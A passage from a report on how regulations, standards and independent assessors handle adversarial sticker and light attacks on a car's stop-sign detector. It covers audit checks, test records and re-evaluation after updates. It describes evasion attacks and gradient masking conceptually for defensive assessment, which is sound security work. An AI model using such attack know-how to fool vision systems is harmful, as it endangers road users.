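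The draft's clauses on adversarial testing cover choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows. An assessor needs that statement to interpret any result. These clauses take up less than two pages. The clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with several others, so it can't contain detailed limits for every kind of vision system, and the developer will still have to justify a limit for stop signs.

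The draft describes an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected input. Taken alone, this description could exclude stickers that cover a fifth of a sign, and a false stop sign on a T-shirt isn't an altered version of an expected input. The draft defines model evasion more broadly, as an attack that alters the correct behaviour of an AI system on specific inputs or classes of inputs. A test team should work from that broader definition. Otherwise, it may test only faint changes to pixels and omit the attacks that have worked on the road.

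The draft accepts that "AI-specific cybersecurity risks cannot be fully eliminated" and doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible when, for example, a certified defence runs too slowly for a moving car. But it also means that two companies could follow the standard and reach very different levels of protection, so the quality of the justification will matter as much as the list of measures.

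The draft is written for high-risk systems, but other developers may use it too. The stop-sign developer could follow it voluntarily and would then have much of the evidence ready if vehicle rules later adopt Article 15.

The public consultation is over, but the standard isn't finished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the comment period. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry in StandICT.eu's online catalogue of standards, still lists it as a draft. A formal vote would normally follow, but CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that it can be skipped if the consultation is favourable, as an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up standards for the AI Act. If the vote is skipped, comments go into the next version, so the first published edition might still have a weak testing clause even if an expert has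 pointed out the weakness.

### Hackers, stickers and UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding security rule for cars in the EU, where it has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. An authority first certifies the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes for finding, rating, treating and testing risks, and for responding to attacks on cars in use. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority then approves each type of vehicle, after the manufacturer has assessed the risks to that type, protected it against them and tested the protection. Many manufacturers organise this work with ISO/SAE 21434, the standard used earlier in this report to rate attacks on the detector.

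The regulation doesn't mention adversarial examples, and a manufacturer could argue that it doesn't cover stickers on street signs. It defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and someone who puts a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any component of the car.

The regulation's list of threats supports the opposite reading. It includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, such as by using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. Like a sticker, the magnet makes a sensor report something misleading without anyone breaking into the software. The comparison isn't exact, because the magnet has to be on or near the car. Still, the regulation requires an exhaustive risk assessment, so a manufacturer that leaves stickers out of its assessment takes the greater legal risk.

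UN rules on automated driving cover the safety of the whole system. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that cyberattacks not impair the system, but manufacturers demonstrate this by complying with Regulation 155. The UN's broader rules on automated driving systems centre on a safety management system, a safety case, tests on tracks and public roads, and reporting from vehicles in use. The argument about stickers would fit naturally in the safety case. But if the manufacturer refers all questions about attacks to Regulation 155, and its security team considers only hackers, neither the safety team nor the security team will have assessed stickers.

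### Standards for failures by chance

The voluntary standards for automotive safety mostly deal with accidental causes. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics, such as a failed memory chip or a software fault. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera misses a stop sign in low sun. The developer has to look for conditions that trigger such failures, improve the system and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

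ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the car seems to be in control, but excludes cybersecurity threats. This boundary is awkward for a vision system because the vehicle can't distinguish accidental failures from attacks and needs the same safe response to both. For example, if a detector misses a stop sign because a football fan put a club sticker on it, the failure falls under ISO 21448, but if an attacker designed a sticker of the same size to cause that failure, it is a security matter.

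ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI. It gives guidance on deriving safety requirements, managing data, testing the model and monitoring it in use. It explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for one set of detailed requirements to make the risk acceptably low in every case. The developer therefore has to build an assurance argument for each system.

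ISO/PAS 8800 covers only undesired behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. A developer could describe failure to detect a road sign with stickers on it as an inadequate output, but the standard's table of contents lists no clause on cybersecurity or attackers. This may partly explain why the BSI use case, which applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a road-sign detector, leaves out deliberately altered signs.

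ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, but its catalogue lists two preliminary successor projects as abandoned. A revision could add attacks to its scope, but developers can't count on it.

ISO/TS 5083 applies to the whole automated vehicle rather than the AI component. It gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems, and one annex applies the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 to them. It also covers cybersecurity where that affects safety, so it is the best of these standards for connecting the two, but it is guidance and doesn't replace a security assessment.

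A carmaker could follow all these documents and still not address sticker attacks. Its safety team can correctly say that ISO 21448 excludes deliberate threats, while its security team can cite the definition in Regulation 155 and argue that nobody has attacked the car's electronics. The simplest remedy is to list sticker attacks in the threat model and make one team responsible for the evidence.

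### Aircraft: rules still in preparation

Aviation security rules have a similar boundary. For large aeroplanes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could affect safety. This covers tampering with the data from a landing camera, but it doesn't obviously cover painting a pattern beside a runway to mislead the camera, because that doesn't interfere with the aircraft electronically.

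In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and accepted comments until February 2026. The proposal contains detailed specifications for machine learning and acceptable ways to meet them, and draws on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. The notice indicates what EASA may require later, but isn't binding.

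EASA's preparatory work includes a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which asks applicants to identify security risks that affect safety, including threats that machine learning introduces. An applicant with a camera-based landing aid would have good reason to include the painted pattern among those risks, even though older security rules might not cover it.

Aviation also aims to keep failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely below about one per billion flight hours. As with stickers on stop signs, nobody can predict how often people will paint adversarial patterns, so this target doesn't determine how many attacks may fool a vision model.

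### Medical devices in the United States

US law requires the makers of many connected medical devices to show how they will find and fix security weaknesses, and to list each device's software components. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the evidence it expects before a device goes on sale, including a threat model, a security risk assessment and security tests. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it must be ready to show that its own approach meets the law.

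The FDA says in its guidance that past data can't establish how likely a security incident is, and tells manufacturers to assess instead how easily someone could exploit a weakness. This is similar to the ratings used for cars, which measure the effort an attack would take.

Draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices is more specific, listing model evasion alongside threats such as data poisoning and model theft. It recommends explaining how the device's security measures address such risks, but sets no minimum accuracy under attack.

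General cybersecurity rules may protect software that reads medical scans better than they protect a stop-sign detector. Someone who wants to alter a scan usually has to reach the image file through the hospital's network or the scanner's software, and access controls and checks that a file hasn't changed can block that route. On the road, an attacker can put stickers on the sign itself without touching any of the car's files, so those controls don't block the attack.

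### Comparing the sectors

| Rule or document | Binding? | Attack named? | Numerical threshold for attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Yes, for systems it reaches directly, from the dates above | Adversarial examples and model evasion | No |
| prEN 18282 | Voluntary, still a draft | Adversarial attacks and model evasion | A short clause on acceptance criteria |
| Cars: UN Regulation 155 | Yes, where countries apply it | Cyberattacks, but not adversarial examples | No |
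| Cars: ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | No; they address accidental causes | No |
| Aircraft: EASA's AI proposal and concept paper | Not binding | Security threats specific to machine learning | No |
| US medical devices: security law | Yes, for the connected devices it covers | Cybersecurity weaknesses in general | No |
| US medical devices: FDA guidance | Not binding | Model evasion, in the AI guidance | No |

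Carmakers must comply with Regulation 155, which never mentions adversarial examples. The documents that name evasion attacks most explicitly are not binding on them. No binding rule in the table sets a threshold that the stop-sign developer could adopt, so if the developer promises that the vehicle will stop on 99% of attacked approaches, it has chosen that number itself and must defend it to the approval authority.

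## How do assessors check the plan, and what reopens it?

The developer claims that the vehicle stops on 99% of attacked approaches, and the approval authority has to decide whether to believe it. So far the developer's own team has designed the stickers, driven the tests and decided which runs to count. An assessor checks that work, and the check is most useful if the assessor is independent of the developer and repeats some of the tests instead of only reading the reports.

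### Who does the checking?

The assessor closest to the work is an internal reviewer, a colleague from outside the detector team. This reviewer can see all the code and check every release, but works for the same employer and toward the same launch date as the people under review.

UL 4600 is a US safety standard for self-driving vehicles, which the non-profit Underwriters Laboratories first published in April 2020. It requires an independent assessor, but the assessor doesn't have to come from outside the company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's principal contributors. Phil Koopman, the lead technical contributor, encourages companies to hire an outside firm such as Lloyd's Register, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Companies receive no certificate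 for complying and may keep the assessor's approval private.

According to the same list of questions and answers, the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team review its technical content. An assessor could therefore confirm that the safety case cites a report on sticker tests without checking whether the stickers were effective attacks. As UL described the proposed standard, it required security but left the details out of scope, and it set no acceptable level of risk. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements on independent and external assessment. That edition is no longer current either, so a developer should check these points in the latest text.

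In vehicle approval, the authority can appoint a technical service, an outside organisation that tests vehicles and inspects documents on its behalf. A notified body does a similar job for medical devices in the EU. Manufacturers normally pay both kinds of assessor, which therefore need rules against conflicts of interest. One such rule, in *UL Schemes and Certification Bodies*, bars UL Solutions, a commercial testing company, from selling consultancy to manufacturers whose medical devices it assesses as a notified body, so it can't design a defence for a customer and then judge it.

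The authority makes the final decision, and newer rules leave more to its judgement. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles combine performance tests with the manufacturer's own safety documentation because the systems are so complex (EUR-Lex). The UN's broader rules for automated driving also rely more on the safety case, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs. Draft guidance for the UN rules also covers confirmatory testing, in which an authority could check some of the manufacturer's results itself. The UN's vehicle forum approved the rules in June 2026, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026), but they aren't in force yet. The UN notified governments of the new regulation on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object (United Nations, 2026).

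### An audit of the stop-sign plan

The assessor first checks whether the evidence is about the detector in the car, by comparing a cryptographic hash of the car's model weights with the hash in each test report. A cryptographic hash is a short code that changes if even one bit of a file changes. If the hashes differ, for example because the team tested only the uncompressed model, most of the attack evidence is about a different detector.

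The assessor then follows each route in the threat model to a measure, a test and a result. For projected light, for example, the assessor should find a monitor that flags abrupt changes in brightness, and test approaches driven at dusk and at night. If the team drove every run at noon, it hasn't tested the monitor, even if the safety case cites the test report. For an altered camera feed, a risk the developer accepted, the assessor looks for the written claim that an attacker would need a long time inside the vehicle, and for the penetration test that supports it.

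Next, the assessor checks whether the attacks were strong and took the defences into account. The assessor looks for the signs of gradient masking described earlier, and can also ask the team to run the same attack on an undefended detector. If the stickers fail there too, their failure against the hardened detector is no evidence of robustness. Even if they succeed, the attack may be badly suited to the defence, so the assessor should also have an expert attack the defended system from scratch.

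The number of random starting points also matters. If a search finds a working sticker from one starting point in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of finding nothing, while 30 runs have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The assessor then chooses a sample of the tests and reruns them on the exact model that the developer will release. Suppose the team reported 300 attacked approaches without a failure. If 30 of those results are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only three are wrong, the chance is 27%, yet three failures in 300 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 2.6%. The assessor should therefore add the runs that came closest to failing, such as approaches on which the sign entered the database at 28 metres, just before the car had to start braking.

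Discarded runs can hide failures. Suppose the team drove 320 approaches, discarded 20 as invalid and reported the other 300, all successful. If video shows that the car missed the sign on five of the discarded runs and nothing had gone wrong with the test, the true record is five failures in 305 approaches. Failure rates of up to about 3.4% remain plausible, so the evidence no longer supports the 99% claim. Some exclusions are legitimate, for example when a lorry blocks the sign, but the team should write the exclusion rules before testing and apply them to successful stops too.

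On the test track, the assessor sets off the monitor's alarm in a moving car, because the team's laboratory tests may have measured only how quickly the monitor raises the alarm, and not how long the signal takes to reach the brakes. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres during a one-second delay. If the alarm comes with 35 metres left, the car has only 21 metres when it starts to respond, but it needs 26 metres to stop.

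The assessor can start with an easy test, covering the camera. UN Regulation 171 requires driver assistance systems to detect and respond to failures such as a blocked sensor. Passing this test shows that the car responds to an alarm, but not that the monitor detects adversarial stickers. The assessor also needs test runs with attacked signs and with unusual images designed to trigger the alarm.

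Finally, assessors ask who accepted the residual risk and what that person knew. In the earlier illustration, the car failed on 0.2% of attacked approaches to randomly chosen junctions but on 40% of those to unmapped junctions. A manager who saw only the first figure didn't knowingly accept the risk at unmapped junctions. The person who signs also needs the power to delay the release. The robotaxi company Waymo (2025) has published the twelve criteria it uses to decide whether its driving system is ready and described who makes that decision. An assessor can hold a company to criteria like these if the company set them before seeing the results.

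### The records an assessor needs

None of these checks is possible if the team kept only a summary of its results.

| Record | What the assessor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights and software, and the camera settings | Confirm that the team tested the released version |
| Versions of the training and test data | Check that no test images were used in training |
| Attack code, limits, number of steps and stopping point | Judge whether the attack was strong enough |
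| Random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices | Reproduce a sticker search |
| Sticker files, printer, ink and material, with a stored sample of each print | Print the sticker again and check its colours |
| Distance, speed, angle, weather and light level for each run | Repeat an approach and find untested conditions |
| Camera frames and database logs, including those of discarded runs | Count the failures again |
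| Names, dates and reasons for decisions | Question whoever excluded a run or accepted a risk |

The light level should be a meter reading rather than a word like "sunny", because on a sunny day a sign in the shade of a building may receive a tenth of the light that a sign in full sun does.

### What published assessments contain

A few published documents describe parts of this work in practice. None gives an attack's success rate against a named vision system, and none covers aircraft or medical devices.

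The closest example to an attack test is in OECD's *Advai*, a catalogue entry in which the testing company Advai describes its own work on object detection for the security industry. Advai tests a detector before and after deployment, using natural changes, such as camera noise and poor lighting, and small changes optimised to do the most damage. It admits that its tests don't cover every attack, that improving robustness may reduce accuracy, and that customers need a new assessment after the model or data changes.

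Advai also calls its optimised changes a reliable way to assess robustness to natural ones. The earlier comparison of failure rates gives reason to doubt this, since fog can alter an image far more than the attack is allowed to. The entry describes the kind of service Advai sells but gives no results or attack settings, so readers cannot tell how well any detector did.

Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA) gives more detailed advice in a non-binding guide to the cybersecurity duties in the EU's AI Act. One example in AESIA (2025) is a camera system that records attendance at work. An employee might wear a T-shirt with a pattern that makes the system identify him as someone else. The provider scans the system for weaknesses at every release and whenever it adds training data, reviews security every quarter, and has an external audit every year. In another example, a separate team runs automated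 attacks each time the developers change the model, and adds new attacks as they become known. The stop-sign developer could adopt both routines.

An assessor shouldn't use the guide's list of defences as a checklist. AESIA recommends input randomization, although Athalye and colleagues defeated defences of that kind in 2018. It also recommends feature squeezing, which often reduces the number of colour levels, much as the rounding filter did in the earlier example of gradient masking. AESIA suggests obfuscating the model to hinder attackers, but also wants systems to remain secure if the model becomes public. The assessor can test only the second aim, by checking whether the vehicle still stops when the attacker has the weights.

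The best-known audit of a driving company dealt mainly with procedures. Waymo (2025) reports that the German testing company TÜV SÜD spent several months reviewing its safety case programme and remote assistance. For the safety case, the auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. This is evidence that Waymo has a sound procedure for making and checking safety claims. But Waymo mentions no attack tests or model reruns, so we can't tell from the audit whether its cars would stop at a stop sign altered with stickers.

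In an earlier review, TÜV SÜD also took part in closed-course tests of whether Waymo's cars recognised instructions from officers, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). An assessor could use the same kind of course to test whether cars recognise road signs with stickers on them.

### What reopens the plan

The plan should name the events that reopen it and give each one a responsible person and a deadline. Retraining the model is the most obvious event, but changing the camera can matter just as much, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose a certificate covers patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and a sticker fills that area in the current camera's image. On a camera with twice the resolution in each direction, the same sticker may fill 64 by 64 pixels, and the certificate would no longer apply to it.

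A wider operational design domain brings different junctions as well as different weather. If one stop sign in 50 is unmapped in the new area, rather than one in 200, and stickers still hide the sign from the camera on 40% of approaches, the failure rate at randomly chosen junctions rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. That still meets the 99% target, but by only 0.2 percentage points.

The California Public Utilities Commission has a rule of this kind for driverless taxis. It applies to changes that would materially affect a company's passenger safety plan. After the state's motor vehicle department let Waymo use a new vehicle and expand to more areas, including San Diego and Sacramento, the company asked the commission to approve an updated plan. The plan isn't about attacks, but the stop-sign developer also has to decide which changes are material. For evidence from attack tests, any change to the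 model's weights should count as material.

When someone publishes a new attack, the team should first try it on the released model in simulation, which may take days rather than weeks, then print it if it works there. A leak of the model's weights or a change in the rules also reopens the plan. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party approved a supplement in September 2026 that clarifies the scope of Regulation 155. Carmakers need to check whether it affects their duty to consider sticker attacks.

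### Finding attacks in fleet data

A field incident can reopen the plan only if the developer notices it. The new UN rules require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences in service, according to Connected Automated Driving. But if a car fails to stop at an empty junction, there may be no crash to report, and the developer may not notice the failure.

General safety indicators could also miss it. For example, neither distance to the vehicle ahead nor time to collision would register a missed stop sign on an empty road. European Commission researchers tested both indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. Distance separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the ROC curve of 0.883, and time to collision with 0.832.

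The operator can look for missed signs directly by comparing the fleet's detections with the map. Suppose it investigates whenever three of the last five cars have missed the same mapped sign. If stickers hide the sign on 90% of approaches, the first five cars have a 99% chance of triggering an investigation. If ordinary misses are independent and occur on 0.1% of approaches, five cars have about a 1 in 100 million chance of triggering a false alarm. At 200,000 sign passes a day, as in the earlier fleet example, there would be roughly one false alarm every 500 days, compared with about 200 a day from monitors that check each sign separately.

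Real misses aren't independent, because a sign that is missing or hidden by a branch affects every car, but misses with these causes also deserve an investigation. The method can't protect the first few cars, and it doesn't work at junctions that are missing from the map.

An investigator still has to find the cause. In comments to the California regulator about cars that had stopped in traffic, Waymo wrote that only expert manual review of each event could establish whether the car had really needed remote help. The cause is harder to find when a single network does everything from reading the image to choosing the action. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has raised concerns in UN discussions about reproducibility and root-cause analysis for such systems. With the stop-sign detector, an investigator can at least check whether there is a database entry and compare the result with the camera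 frames.

### Which evidence survives a software update?

If the developer retrains the detector to recognise temporary stop signs at roadworks, the evidence about attacks must be reviewed again because the weights have changed. This applies even if the camera, map, monitor and braking software stay the same and nobody meant to change security.

| Evidence | After the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
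| Threat model | Keep after a review | The attackers and their means are the same |
| Measurements of printed colours | Keep | The printer and camera are the same |
| Penetration tests of the camera's data path | Keep if only the weights changed | The tests concerned ports and networks |
| Stopping distances | Keep after timing the new model | An extra 0.1 seconds adds 1.4 metres at 50 km/h |
| Approaches with a covered sign | Repeat a sample | The map should still make the car stop |
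| Response to an alarm | Repeat a sample | The link from monitor to brakes is the same |
| Results on clean signs | Produce again | Retraining can cause new misses and false reports |
| Sticker tests and certificates | Produce again | Both depend on the weights |
| Monitor's detection and false-alarm rates | Produce again | The monitor may rely on the detector's scores |
| Acceptance of the residual risk | Sign again | The failure rates may have changed |

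The team can shorten the 30 days of tests on clean signs by running the new detector on camera frames recorded during earlier approaches, which is much faster than driving new ones. The frames from before the car began to brake would have been the same with either detector. The team must keep these recordings out of the training data, and should add new ones regularly so that it doesn't gradually tune the detector to a fixed test.

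Replaying the old sticker runs is much less useful. The team optimised those stickers against the old weights, so if the stickers fail now, the result shows only that an outdated attack doesn't transfer. An attacker would design new stickers, so the team has to do the same before driving the 300 attacked approaches again.

### Secrecy, skills and money

An assessor without access to the model's weights can run only black-box attacks, and so can't check a claim about an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Developers have commercial reasons to refuse access. UL 4600 doesn't require them to disclose the contents of the safety case to outsiders, and the assessment report covers only how far the developer meets the standard. One compromise is for the assessor to run the attacks on the developer's computers and take away only the results. If the detector comes from a supplier, the vehicle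 developer needs a contract that allows this. AESIA recommends contracts that require regular security audits and give the customer the results.

Assessors need skill as well as access, because designing an adaptive attack takes specialist knowledge that an inspector of brakes and electronics may not have. In the UN discussions, Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence would also apply to countries that receive approvals granted elsewhere. The United Kingdom answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). One authority that can't judge attack tests could therefore affect road safety in many countries. The UN forum is also preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles, but it isn't due until June 2027.

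The developer usually chooses and pays the assessor, who may lose customers by being strict. Banning assessors from consultancy removes only one conflict of interest. It would help more if the authority chose the assessor, or at least received the full report directly from the assessor, including discarded runs and any tests the developer refused to allow.

Publishing some test details could help attackers. A working sticker file is the most sensitive, since the earlier ratings raised the risk to Critical for a published design that works without a test car. Publishing the threat model, the type of attack, the number of approaches and the failure rate would help them much less, and it lets outside experts notice if the attack was too weak. The developer can publish those and give the sticker files only to the assessor and to other manufacturers whose detectors may be vulnerable, at least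 until the vehicles on the road have a fix.
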